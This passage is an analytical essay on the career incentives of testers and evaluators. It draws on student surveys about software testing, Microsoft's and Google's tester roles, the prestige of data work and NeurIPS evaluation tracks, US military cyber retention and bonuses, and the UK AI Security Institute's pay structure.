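Software testers, like AI evaluators, look for faults in systems that other people build, and researchers have studied testers' career choices for longer. Luiz Fernando Capretz, a software engineering researcher in Canada, and colleagues have asked students in several countries how likely they are to become testers and what they see as the advantages and drawbacks of the career.

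Few students want a career in software testing. Of the 70 computer-engineering students in India who gave usable answers in *Why a Testing Career Is Not the First Choice of Engineers* (2016), five said yes to such a career, 33 said maybe, 22 said no and 10 said certainly not. *Comparing Popularity of Testing Careers among Canadian, Chinese, Indian Students* (2019) covers 85 students in Canada, 99 in China and 70 in India. In one of the three countries, 58% rejected a testing career, including 31% who answered "certainly no". *Roadblocks to Attracting Students to Software Testing Careers* (2022), which compares Malaysia and Brazil, reports milder attitudes, with 27% of one group ruling out testing.

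*Myths and Facts about a Career in Software Testing* (2023) pools the answers of 648 students from earlier surveys and finds that those with no interest in testing always far outnumber those who would choose it. Because it reuses those answers, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier surveys' results.

The students' reasons differ greatly between countries. *What Pakistani Computer Science and Software Engineering Students Think about Software Testing?* (2023) surveyed 88 students, and *What UAE Software Students Think about Software Testing* (2022) ran the same survey in the United Arab Emirates.

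| Opinion volunteered by students | Pakistan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Projects treat testers as second-class citizens | 25% | 6% |
| Testers earn less than people in other roles | 20% | 7% |
| Testing requires critical thinking | 43% | 14% |

In the Emirates, 38% of students named higher pay as an advantage of testing. Students in Pakistan complained most often that testing is difficult and requires expertise (60%), followed by tedium (41%) and poor career progression (30%). The complaint about second-class treatment is plainly about prestige, but the one about difficulty probably isn't, because people don't usually look down on a job for being too hard.

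Some of the reluctance to work in testing comes from not knowing what it involves. Students in *Roadblocks to Attracting Students to Software Testing Careers* associated testing with monotony and a lack of coding, and some saw no connection between testing and the rest of software development. Others had taken a course on testing or encountered it in an internship, and wanted to do more of it.

These surveys asked students only about testing, which seriously weakens them as evidence that testing has unusually low prestige. Five out of 70 is 7%, which might be unremarkable, since the average specialty would attract 10% if each student chose one of ten. The surveys also record only what students expected to do. *Social Aspects of Software Testing* (2022) acknowledges that its own survey of Asian students did not follow their answers over time. A student who says "maybe" at 20 may later take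 the first decent job on offer, whether or not it is in testing.

*Studies on the Software Testing Profession* (2019) cites Weyuker and colleagues' observation that the most skilled testers regularly became programmers, analysts or system architects in the same company, because most professionals didn't consider a testing career advantageous enough.

### How Microsoft and Google changed the tester's job

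Microsoft once had two kinds of tester. Software test engineers needed less programming skill, while software design engineers in test (SDETs) wrote programs to test other programs. According to a Microsoft staff blog, the company decided it needed more automated testing and took steps to eliminate the less technical job. The testers who remained had the programming skill that developers prized.

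Testers at Microsoft also had a career ladder. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, they could rise to test architect, or to team lead and then test manager. Those who only wanted to write code could become developers, and many did. Until about 2014, teams commonly had one tester for every two developers. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter, joined a Skype team in 2012 that had 12 developers, six testers and a test lead.

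So testers at Microsoft were numerous and had formal rank and a path to promotion, but many still left for development. This fits the idea that testing had less prestige, but they may have enjoyed coding more, or wanted experience that other employers would pay for. The account gives no figure for how many moved, and doesn't show whether developers moved into testing at a similar rate.

Microsoft retired the role of software development engineer in test (SDET) in 2014 and merged testing with development. Leadership in Tech's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance* (2023), a summary of Orosz's article, lists better code, faster discovery of bugs and more satisfied engineers among the benefits. In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, a former tester described the first five months without that title as "awesome". The writer had become a developer on a team that collects data on how software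 runs, and no longer wrote tests for other people or signed off on their work.

A merger like this removes the stigma of being a tester by abolishing the separate job and giving each engineer both tasks again. The multitask model predicts that rewards for building will then crowd out checking. Less checking may matter little for ordinary software, where users soon find a bug and the company can send out a fix. It is riskier where a flaw is rare and could cause serious harm before anyone notices it.

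In 2016 Google renamed its "software engineer in test" role "software engineer, tools and infrastructure" and kept "test engineer" as a separate role. Google (2016) explained that many engineers find one of the two jobs more interesting than the other, and that separate roles are simpler than one role with a long list of duties that many engineers wouldn't perform. The new title describes its holders by what they build, as one would expect if building has more prestige than testing, though Google did not give prestige as a reason.

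### Model work and data work

Machine learning has had a similar ranking of tasks, at least in the recent past. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries, conducted between May and July 2020. The practitioners were applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and poaching, where mistakes can injure people or do lasting damage.

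The title quotes an interviewee who worked on health care in India. Practitioners told the researchers that working on models was the way to gain prestige and move up in the field. Papers about models attracted citations, which made practitioners competitive for jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded, and practitioners tended to regard data work as mere "operations".

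Neglect of the data led to "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a series of later failures. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some models for detecting eye disease, trained on clean images, failed when real images had small specks of dust on them. The slowest cascades took two or three years to emerge. By then, the people who had neglected the data could already have received credit for the model and changed jobs.

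Preparing data is different from evaluating a finished system, but the best results of both are prevented failures, which nobody sees. The study by Sambasivan and colleagues is fairly good evidence about prestige because the people who described model work as ranking above data work were mostly technical leads, founders and developers, many of whom could have benefited from that ranking. It is weaker evidence about careers because the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts and did not compare the promotions or departures of data specialists with those of model specialists.

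### Evaluation papers at conferences

Sambasivan and colleagues also complained that machine-learning conferences relegated datasets to tracks outside the mainstream. This matters for careers because researchers in the field publish much of their work at conferences.

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, conceded part of the complaint in 2021 when it created a track for datasets and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, wrote that the conference offered too few incentives for such work. It had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year focused on new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. One cause was that the reviewing rules suited papers about algorithms. For instance, reviewers were not supposed to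 know who had written a paper, but hiding who made a dataset is often impossible.

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the new track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. These papers appeared in a separate volume, but those from 2022 on are in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of submissions, or about 460 papers, while the main track accepted 25.8%. Those 460 papers were roughly 30 times the yearly number before the track existed. One of the four papers that NeurIPS (2025) chose as the best of the conference came from this track.

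For 2026 the NeurIPS organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) describes evaluation as a scientific object that researchers can study and improve. The track welcomes audits, repetitions of earlier evaluations, negative results and new methods of adversarial testing (red-teaming). A paper need not introduce a model or beat an earlier score. The ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026), a contest for checking published findings, has also become an official part of the conference and has accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December.

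In Abbott's terms, the organisers are trying to move evaluation into the field's core knowledge. They have clearly made it easier to build a publication record in evaluation. It is less certain that colleagues respect that record as much as one in model design. The two tracks have equal acceptance rates and so are about equally selective, but a hiring committee could still discount papers from the evaluation track. The organisers also expect the 2026 changes to bring in papers that researchers would previously have sent to the main track. Those papers could raise the evaluation track's standing, or they could be respected less because they appear there.

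The track also favours some kinds of evaluation over others. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the track's accepted papers in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. In a survey of 851 authors, 58% agreed that the stricter requirements that year had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 25% thought review quality needed improvement. Some of the dissatisfied authors complained that reviewers cared more about novel methods than about real-world impact. Such reviewers may reject the work of an evaluator who spends a year carefully applying an existing test to six versions of a commercial model.

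### Safety as an attraction

Some safety work carries high prestige. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more powerful than today's. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Sutskever's role suggests that OpenAI's researchers did not look down on the work.

Both men left in May 2024, and Leike joined the rival company Anthropic to do almost the same job. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) took Leike's move as a sign that a company's record on safety may be starting to influence where AI researchers work. Anthropic's founders included former OpenAI executives who had left over concerns that OpenAI was putting commerce before safety. At the time, experienced researchers could reportedly get pay packages of up to $10 million.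 Lazzaro suggested that governments, which can't match such pay, might also attract people by offering them a chance to make AI safer.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on a few famous people. Lazzaro gives no figures for how many applicants Anthropic's reputation attracted, or how many turned down better-paid offers. Leike's move shows that he was more attached to safety research than to a particular employer. If most recruits are like him, a company with a good reputation will gain safety staff largely by taking them from rivals. Its reputation will increase the total number of safety staff only if it also draws in people who would otherwise have done something else, or keeps people in the field who would otherwise have left.

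Researchers may admire a colleague's work without giving up any of their own computing time for it. The superalignment team had prestige, but Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave it the resources it had promised. The company disbanded the team less than a year after creating it.

### Publishable research and routine evaluation

At Anthropic, Leike planned to work on ways to supervise AI systems that people can't easily check, on training strong models under the guidance of weaker ones, and on automating safety research. All of these can lead to papers that other researchers will read and cite. Running the same set of tests before every release also counts as safety work, but it has little in common with this research. The work of building AI systems is similarly divided between publishable research and routine tasks.

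| | Publishable research | Routine work |
|---|---|---|
| **Building** | A new way to train models | Cleaning data, fixing faults in a product |
| **Safety** | A new way to supervise or test models | Repeating standard tests on each version |

Among researchers, prestige seems to depend more on whether work is publishable or routine than on whether it is building or safety work. Sambasivan and colleagues found that data work had little prestige even though it is part of building, while Superalignment, which was safety work, had a great deal. The growth of the NeurIPS track also helps people who invent evaluations much more than people who carry them out.

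The Microsoft testers don't fit this pattern. Those who became developers moved from one kind of unpublished work to another, and at least one was delighted with the change. Students in the Capretz surveys also compared testing with ordinary programming, which rarely leads to a paper. In product companies, the division does seem to be between building and testing.

Abbott's theory can account for both patterns if each group most values the skill it considers its own. For researchers that skill is finding new methods, and for developers it is writing software that people use. AI companies employ both, so the inventor of a clever test may have high standing among the researchers and much less among the developers whose product launch the test delays. Routine evaluation is at a disadvantage with both groups. This is an inference, since AI company staff did not rank one another's jobs in any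 of these studies.

If reputation depends on publishing papers, a safety team may keep its researchers and still lose the people who run the tests. A company needs evaluators to repeat tests on each new version of a model, because a safeguard that held in the seventh version may fail in the eighth. But repeated tests are hard to turn into a paper, especially if the results explain how to defeat a safeguard, so an evaluator who wants a good reputation has reason to spend less time on them.

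A company could respond by giving everyone who runs routine tests some time for publishable research. This would make the job more attractive and might improve the tests, since someone who has run a test many times probably knows its faults. But the research would draw evaluators' attention away from the next round of testing, and a good paper would show rival employers whom to recruit.

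## Specialist ladders, rotation and the military cyber workforce

An evaluator can run out of promotions even when her colleagues respect her. She might join a testing team, get two or three promotions in her first six years, and reach the highest grade her employer has for testers. After that her pay barely changes, and every vacancy above her is for managing a team or running something other than testing. She takes one of these jobs. Within months she is spending her days on budgets and appraisals instead of testing, and within a few years her knowledge of how systems fail is out of date.

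Rivals can easily recruit a specialist who stays in her grade by offering her the same work at a higher one. She may want the higher grade for more than the money, since people often need a senior title to attend the meeting about a release.

### Management, rotation and up-or-out

The employer in this story has a management-only ladder. Many organisations have one without having chosen it, because they needed managers at the top and didn't think about who else belonged there.

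Under generalist rotation, employees change subject every few years and promotion rewards breadth, so people leave their specialty before they reach the top of it. Policy officials in Britain's civil service usually have to change posts to get a higher grade, and the new post may be in an unrelated field. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in 2019 that excessive movement of this kind cost the civil service £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost output. That is a small sum for a national government, and the institute was more worried about the lost expertise, which is much harder to price.

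Rotation can remove a lot of expertise even if the attrition rate is zero. If a job takes *L* years to learn, each posting lasts *T* years, and people start at evenly spread dates, the share of staff who know their job is 1 − *L*/*T*. For a job that takes 18 months to learn, that is 75% with six-year postings, 50% with three-year postings and 25% with two-year postings. But rotation also produces senior people who understand more than one part of the organisation, and it gives examiners less time to grow fond of the people they examine.

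Up-or-out promotion removes people who would happily have stayed in their grade. Under a 1980 US law, a military officer in the middle ranks generally has to leave or retire after promotion boards have passed him over twice. The rule keeps the officer corps young and opens up posts for junior officers, but it is hard on specialists with little command experience. Suppose a specialist has a 50% chance of promotion each time a board considers him, while an officer with a conventional career has an 80% chance. With two attempts at each rank, the specialist has a 75% chance of earning one promotion and a 56% chance of earning two. The conventional officer has a 92% chance of earning two. The rule would therefore force out 44% of the specialists and 8% of the conventional officers before their second promotion.

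### What engineers want from a technical ladder

The standard remedy for a management-only ladder is a dual ladder, with parallel grades for managers and technical specialists. In principle, a principal engineer has the same rank and salary as a head of department. In *The Dual Ladder* (1986), long the best-known test of the idea, Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists at nine American organisations. They asked whether respondents would prefer more managerial responsibility, advancement on the technical ladder or more interesting technical work.

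The usual argument for two ladders is that some engineers want to manage and the rest want to climb as specialists, according to *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), a blog post about a study by Allen and Katz. The study found that many engineers wanted neither and preferred more interesting projects, and that their share rose strongly with age. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare plot these preferences by age separately for 351 people on the technical ladder and 374 managers. The slides also list a 1991 paper in which Allen and Katz revisited why engineers lose interest in the dual ladder as they age.

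The result has several possible explanations. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of growing older from differences between generations. Engineers who were passed over for promotion may have persuaded themselves that they never wanted it, and people who ask for interesting projects in a questionnaire may still leave for a better title. But the result should worry anyone who expects a new grade to keep a tester in her job. If she wants a new problem, promoting her to "principal evaluator" and giving her the same tests to run on the next version won't help much.

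Technical ladders also tend to deteriorate. The top specialist grade often carries a title and a salary but no staff, budget or power to stop anything, so ambitious people see that management offers better prospects. Managers then start giving the technical grade to loyal engineers as a reward for long service, or to department heads who turned out to be bad managers but whom nobody wants to demote.

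A few such appointments can change what the grade means. Suppose a company starts with 20 principal engineers who all earned the title, and 10% leave each year. If half of the replacements are strong specialists and half are managers whom the company wants out of the way, about four of the 20 will be displaced managers after five years and six or seven after ten. Colleagues can't always tell which are which, so they respect all 20 less. Strong engineers may then turn down the grade, which leaves more places for displaced managers. Having a panel of specialists decide who gets the grade would slow this down, provided senior managers can't overrule the panel to place someone.

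### Training operators for one tour of duty

The American military combines rotation with up-or-out promotion, and auditors and researchers have studied its cyber workforce more closely than almost any comparable group of specialists. Only some of this workforce are safety and evaluation staff in the strict sense, such as the network defenders who look for weaknesses and intruders in the military's own systems. Other operators break into foreign systems. But all of them, like the people who test AI models for security flaws, have scarce technical skills that civilian employers want.

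The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit cyber personnel and lend them to US Cyber Command, which runs operations. The services manage people by career field, the broad occupation in which they enlisted, while Cyber Command assigns them by work role, their specific job on a mission team. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well this arrangement retained people between 2017 and 2021.

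Its main example is the interactive on-net operator, who works live inside computer networks. Training and certifying one takes from one to nearly three years, on top of the training for the person's career field. Officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000. The Navy and the Air Force required three years of service in return, which Navy personnel officials described as roughly one assignment. The Marine Corps required no additional service. Army officers had to serve three times the length of their training, but the relevant courses were missing from the Army's regulations and training systems, so career counsellors often couldn't work out how long anyone had to serve. Some officers left the military soon after completing a year-long course that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

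At a training cost of $360,000, the midpoint of the officials' range, the obligations in 2022 compare as follows.

| Trainee | Service owed after training | Training cost per year owed |
|---|---|---|
| Navy or Air Force | 3 years | $120,000 |
| Army, enlisted | 29 months (GAO's estimate) | $149,000 |
| Army, officer | 687 days (GAO's estimate) | $191,000 |
| Marine Corps | At most about 13 months, left over from the first contract | $332,000 |

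The actual cost per year worked is lower because many people stay longer than they have to. The table shows how much time each service could count on.

The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force have since tightened their rules or records as GAO recommended. The Marine Corps introduced an obligation for this training in January 2023, and the Army revised its regulation for officers that August and issued an interim rule for enlisted soldiers. By April 2025 GAO had closed all six recommendations as implemented. Its updates describe new rules and personnel codes but give no figures on whether trained operators now stay longer.

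### Full career fields with empty posts

Overall staffing looked healthy in 2021. Most cyber career fields in the Army, Navy and Air Force had at least 80% of their authorised staff, although four of the six in the Marine Corps did not. The Army's main enlisted cyber field, cyber operations specialist, was 98% staffed.

Those specialists filled eight work roles at Cyber Command. Officials there said that five of the roles had enough people, but that the other three, which the command particularly valued, were critically short. The Army's personnel system couldn't show these shortages because it recorded each soldier's career field but not their work role. Only the Navy tracked work roles centrally. The other services could compile the numbers by hand, but Cyber Command officials told GAO that this generally happened only for a congressional briefing or when a senior official asked.

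The Army and the Air Force have since added work roles to their personnel systems, while the Marine Corps tracks them in a separate system. Adding work roles does not ensure that the data entered is accurate. GAO's *Cyber Personnel* (2024) reviewed a research centre's 31 recommendations on Navy cyber careers. It found that the Navy had carried out or started on 26 of them but still had trouble with its workforce data.

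### Who stays in the Army

In *Retaining the Army's Cyber Expertise*, Wenger, O'Connell and Lytell of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, tried to predict whether the Army would keep its new cyber specialists. None had finished training yet, so the researchers searched the personnel records of soldiers who enlisted between 2001 and 2015 for those who would have met the job's entry requirements. Between 22% and 31% of each year's recruits qualified, far more than the Army needed. The researchers then looked at how long the qualified soldiers had stayed in other jobs.

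After three years, qualified soldiers were about 6 percentage points more likely to be in the Army than otherwise similar soldiers. By the study's figures, each percentage point keeps at least 600 soldiers a year, which is worth about $42 million because each soldier cost about $70,000 to recruit and train. The gap narrowed over the next three years, which suggests that qualified soldiers were less willing than others to reenlist, but they were still more likely to be in the Army after six years.

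The length of the first contract explained most of the differences after the third year. Soldiers with three-year contracts began to leave after three years, and those with five-year contracts left after five. Wenger and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the five-year obligation after training for cyber specialists, and cited earlier research in which recruits cared little about the length of their first contract. Serving soldiers may care more, since Army officials told GAO that few people applied to transfer into two cyber jobs, partly because the move required a top-secret clearance and another 36 months of service.

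The researchers also used a large census survey to compare military pay with civilian earnings. Information security analysts of all ages and education levels had median earnings of $87,300 in 2015, far more than an enlisted soldier earned. Among analysts aged 20 to 34 without a four-year degree, the median was much closer to military pay. So the Army was paying most of its enlisted specialists roughly what they could expect elsewhere, and bonuses could be enough to keep them. The gap between military and civilian pay was larger for soldiers with degrees. Wenger and colleagues warned that many soldiers might also leave because they overestimated civilian salaries.

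None of the soldiers in the data had served as a cyber operations specialist. They had the aptitude for the job but not its two years of training in breaking into networks, and it was this training that the Army feared civilian employers would pay for. The study is therefore good evidence about the kind of person who qualifies, but weaker evidence about what that person does after the training.

### Bonuses and skill pay

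The services have responded mainly with money. According to GAO, they spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021. GAO's 2021 figures for individual services add up to at most $61 million, so the $160 million presumably includes career fields missing from that list, or covers more than one year. Officials acknowledged that they still had difficulty keeping qualified people.

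Despite that admission, the bonuses may have worked, since retention might have been worse without them. Army officials put the cost of replacing a fully trained on-net operator at about $400,000 and the bonus at $92,000, spread over six years. The Army also pays bonuses to people who would have stayed anyway, so the scheme covers its cost only if at least 23% of recipients would otherwise have left ($92,000 is 23% of $400,000). If 60 of 100 operators would have stayed without a bonus, it has to persuade another 18 to stay. The Army's totals don't show whether it does. In 2017 the Army paid 100 cyber operations specialists an average of $29,000, and in 2021 it paid 72 an average of about $49,000. The drop in recipients could mean that the offer had become less attractive or that fewer people were due to reenlist.

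In 2017, GAO recommended that the Pentagon measure whether such payments were an efficient use of money. The Pentagon partly agreed but had not done this by the end of 2022. The services generally judged the payments by whether they met their staffing targets, but a weak civilian job market can help meet those targets and make a payment look effective. A trial that offered different amounts to similar operators would show much more reliably whether the payments are worth the money.

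In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a common scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, as part of "Cybercom 2.0", a wider overhaul of how the military recruits, trains and keeps its cyber force. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces ‘Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay’* (2026), one layer of the scheme rewards operators for reaching a basic, senior or master level of skill, and the other adds a monthly sum for especially demanding duties such as instructing. The budget request for cyber incentive pay in fiscal 2027 was $103 million. In effect, the scheme is a technical ladder based only on pay, since operators can earn more by becoming better at the job, without a higher rank or a team to manage.

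The launch went badly. The new pay was due to replace older schemes, and *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that internal documents showed some troops losing between $100 and $1,000 a month. The services received their instructions three weeks before the start date. The Army's top cyber officer sent commanders talking points that included telling worried soldiers about a loan programme. One former defence official said the payment was meant to show specialists that the department valued them, and that a botched introduction would make them think the opposite. Bloomberg's *US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut in Controversial Plan* (2026) also described a strong internal backlash.

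The Pentagon then relented and put off the pay cuts for a year. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that troops in five work roles can receive the old pay or the new, whichever is higher, until the end of September 2027. People in other roles keep their old payments. In *'Nobody's losing pay'* (Ceder, 2026), the head of Army Cyber Command assured soldiers that their pay was safe. That is true for now, but after the transition, pay will depend strictly on an operator's skill level and current duties.

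The Pentagon says that more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out Cyber Command's operations, earned higher qualifications between June and October. That is a quick response to an incentive, but some of these people may already have had the skill and only needed the certificate, and it is too early to know whether any of them will stay longer. The scheme also does not change promotion boards or postings. A master-level operator can still face a board that prefers commanders, or be sent to a job that does not need her skill. Army and Navy officials told GAO that they could sometimes keep someone in a cyber job or at the same location, usually through an informal agreement with a supervisor. Such an agreement has little force once the supervisor also rotates out.

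### Technical ranks, outside hires and separate pay systems

Warrant officers are the military's nearest equivalent to a technical ladder. They rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers and spend their careers mostly as specialists. The Air Force stopped appointing them in 1959 but brought the rank back in 2024 for cyber and information technology.

Creating a warrant officer rank doesn't guarantee enough people to fill it. In 2021 the Army had filled 68% of its authorised warrant officer posts in cyber warfare and 54% in information protection, while its main enlisted cyber field was nearly full. Army officials blamed high demand for warrant officers everywhere and the pandemic's disruption of the warrant officer candidate school, and expected rebuilding to take two years. The shortfall shows that a technical ladder needs a steady supply of people at the bottom, and that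 an employer who draws them from its own junior specialists may move the shortage down a grade. It doesn't show that warrant officers leave more often than others.

Direct commissioning brings in outside experts as officers without making them start at the lowest rank. Congress authorised a five-year Army pilot for cyber professionals, and Tadjdeh (2018) reported that the Army planned to take five to ten people a year. Recruits would normally get credit for three years' service and start as first lieutenants, close to promotion to captain, whereas a doctor could enter as a colonel. The pilot would add at most 50 people in five years, even if all of them stayed. In 2022 the Army was planning to roughly double its cyber forces over a similar period.

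For civilians, the government has mostly tried to avoid its own pay rules. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016, Congress allowed the Pentagon to create the Cyber Excepted Service, which gives it more freedom in hiring cyber staff and adjusting their pay. RAND has studied the supply, demand and retention of such workers for the department. The Department of Homeland Security went further in 2021 with a system that sets cyber salaries by skill and the market instead of the usual federal grades. The system launched seven years after Congress authorised it. Testing whether either system keeps people would require comparing departures among its members with those among similar staff who stayed on the ordinary scale, and accounting for managers' tendency to offer special terms to the people they most fear losing.

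Special pay, such as the military's bonuses, cannot prevent losses when the government wants fewer staff and is paying people to leave. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and resignations under pressure. Many of those who left had volunteered for a buyout, so the figure mixes voluntary turnover with cuts. People with the best prospects elsewhere also have the most reason to accept a buyout.

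The most radical proposal is a separate military service for cyber. Overell and McDowall of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue in *Generating and Retaining Premier Cyber Warriors* (Real Clear Defense, 2026) that incentive pay solves only part of the problem. In their view, the existing services are built to fight on land, at sea and in the air, and treat cyber as support. A Cyber Force could set its own entry standards and build careers around cyber work. Cyber operations are already somewhat fragmented across the Pentagon. A GAO review collected data from 434 organisations that conduct cyberspace operations and 70 that support them, and advised the Pentagon to consider merging similar training courses.

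Two think tanks estimate that creating a separate Cyber Force would cost $10 billion and take at least a year, Stassis (2026) reported in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected an amendment to create one by 14 votes to 13, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for the results of a study. Nextgov reported that the amendment would have placed the new service under the Army and that its sponsor, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, is still pushing for it. On 14 July the wider defence bill fell short of the three-fifths majority needed to open debate, according to the U.S. Senate's roll call.

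The case for a separate cyber service rests more on reasoning than on retention data. Officers who understand cyber work would probably run fairer promotion boards for cyber specialists. But a new service could easily copy the existing services' up-or-out and rotation rules, and it would hire from the same labour market. Changing those rules for cyber specialists within the existing services would be cheaper, and would show within a few years how many specialists leave because of them.

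### From cyber operators to AI evaluators

AI companies and institutes could adopt the practice of counting people by the work they do. A company might report that its safety team is at full strength when only two of its 40 members know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Like the Army's 98%, the total would be accurate but would hide the shortage that mattered. Companies and institutes could, with little effort, keep a list of how many people can run each important test and who would take over if one of them left.

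Paying for demonstrated skill would also suit evaluators, because a tester could earn more without becoming a manager. Employers would have to agree on what a master evaluator can do, and they would have to revise that standard constantly because the field is so young. The Pentagon's experience also suggests that employers should tell people what they will earn well before the old payments stop.

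Enlistment contracts do not carry over to AI companies. A soldier who has signed for five years can't simply resign, whereas an evaluator at an AI company can usually leave after a few weeks' notice. Shares that vest over several years, or a bonus that she must repay if she leaves early, make leaving expensive but not unlawful. The military can also justify a service obligation by pointing to the hundreds of thousands of dollars it spent on training. AI companies mostly hire people who trained at a university or a rival, and would have trouble claiming that these people owe them anything. A long commitment might also deter such candidates, because they have more job offers than an 18-year-old recruit.

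RAND's reassuring comparison of military and civilian pay held only for young workers without a four-year degree, so it applies poorly to AI evaluators. Most evaluators are graduates and resemble the group for which the gap with civilian pay was large. Government institutes are the most affected, because they compete for staff with the companies whose models they test.

No law requires AI companies to use up-or-out promotion, although some technology firms expect junior engineers to reach a certain grade within a few years. Reorganisations can have much the same effect as rotation. If it takes a year to learn how a company's models fail and the company reshuffles its teams every 18 months, then by the formula 1 − *L*/*T*, only a third of a team's members know the job at any time.

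Knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI than in most military specialties. An operator who trains for two years can expect to use much of what she learned throughout a three-year tour, but a method for defeating one model's safeguards may be useless against its successor. An AI evaluation team therefore benefits less from a long-serving evaluator's familiarity with old models than from her ability to design a test, recognise a misleading result and tell when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. An employer who wants evaluators to develop these skills has to keep giving them new systems to test.

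## Pay, hiring rules and job security in government AI institutes

When an evaluator at a government AI institute gets another job offer, it may well come from a company whose models she has been testing. The institute usually can't raise her salary right away to keep her, as an AI company could, because civil service pay depends on grade. People in the same grade earn much the same whether they test AI models or handle a minister's correspondence.

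To raise a specialist's pay, the government can promote her to a grade meant for people who run large teams, or pay her extra on top of her grade's salary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), relies heavily on extra pay.

### What an AISI evaluator earns

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is paid with the rest of the salary and staff can spend it as they like. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for specialists in controlling AI agents, gives the newer of two published pay scales.

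| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | 39–47% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | 44–50% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | 41–46% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | 40–45% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 49% |

At Level 7, the allowance used to be more than half of the total salary. An older advert, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, listed a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. Base pay for the grade has since risen by £5,835 (8.5%), but the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so AISI still offers new recruits £145,000. The same thing happened at Level 6.

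AISI pays an employer pension contribution of 28.97% on base salary only. At Level 7 this comes to £21,613 a year, £1,690 more than under the old salary split. That is only about 15% of the total salary of £145,000, so a candidate who applies the advertised 28.97% to the total will expect almost twice the actual contribution. The employee's own pension contributions also rise with the base salary, which slightly reduces take-home pay.

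According to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026), the main civil service scheme each year adds 2.32% of an employee's pensionable earnings to their yearly pension. Three years at Level 7 would earn an employee a pension of about £5,200 a year, before adjustments for inflation, or about £10,100 if the allowance counted too. This pension is worth most to someone who plans to stay for decades, and few AI researchers in their twenties and thirties are likely to choose an employer for it.

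### Promotion and the value of the allowance

A promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 adds between £10,000 and £20,000 to the allowance but leaves base pay unchanged, which suggests that the employee's civil service grade doesn't change either. In effect, AISI uses allowances to let technical staff advance without having to manage a department's budget or a hundred people.

The advertised pay scale ends at £145,000. Paying more would be awkward, because a Level 7 evaluator already earns about as much as some of the officials who run divisions of the department. One of DSIT's directors general had a salary of £140,000–£145,000 in 2025–26, before a bonus, and the permanent secretary, who runs the department, had a full-year salary of £170,000–£175,000.

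However, in the same year 13 employees of DSIT and its agencies earned more than the highest-paid director, who received £205,000–£210,000. The best paid of the 13 received £312,000. DSIT's pay figures don't give their jobs, so it's unclear whether any of them work on AI safety.

If an evaluator moved from Level 7 to an ordinary policy post in the same grade and lost the allowance, her salary would fall from £145,000 to £74,605. This pay cut discourages the rotation between subjects through which the civil service loses so much expertise. It also discourages her from taking a post elsewhere in government where her knowledge of AI might be useful, such as one in a health or defence ministry. The allowance doesn't discourage her from joining a company, which will compare its offer with her total salary.

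The adverts don't give the terms that determine how secure the allowance is, such as whether AISI can review or withdraw it, so an evaluator would be sensible to ask about them before accepting a job. An employer can generally change a special payment more easily than the pay of a whole grade. American cyber troops found this when their new incentive scheme put some of them at risk of losing up to $1,000 a month.

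### Hiring without open competition

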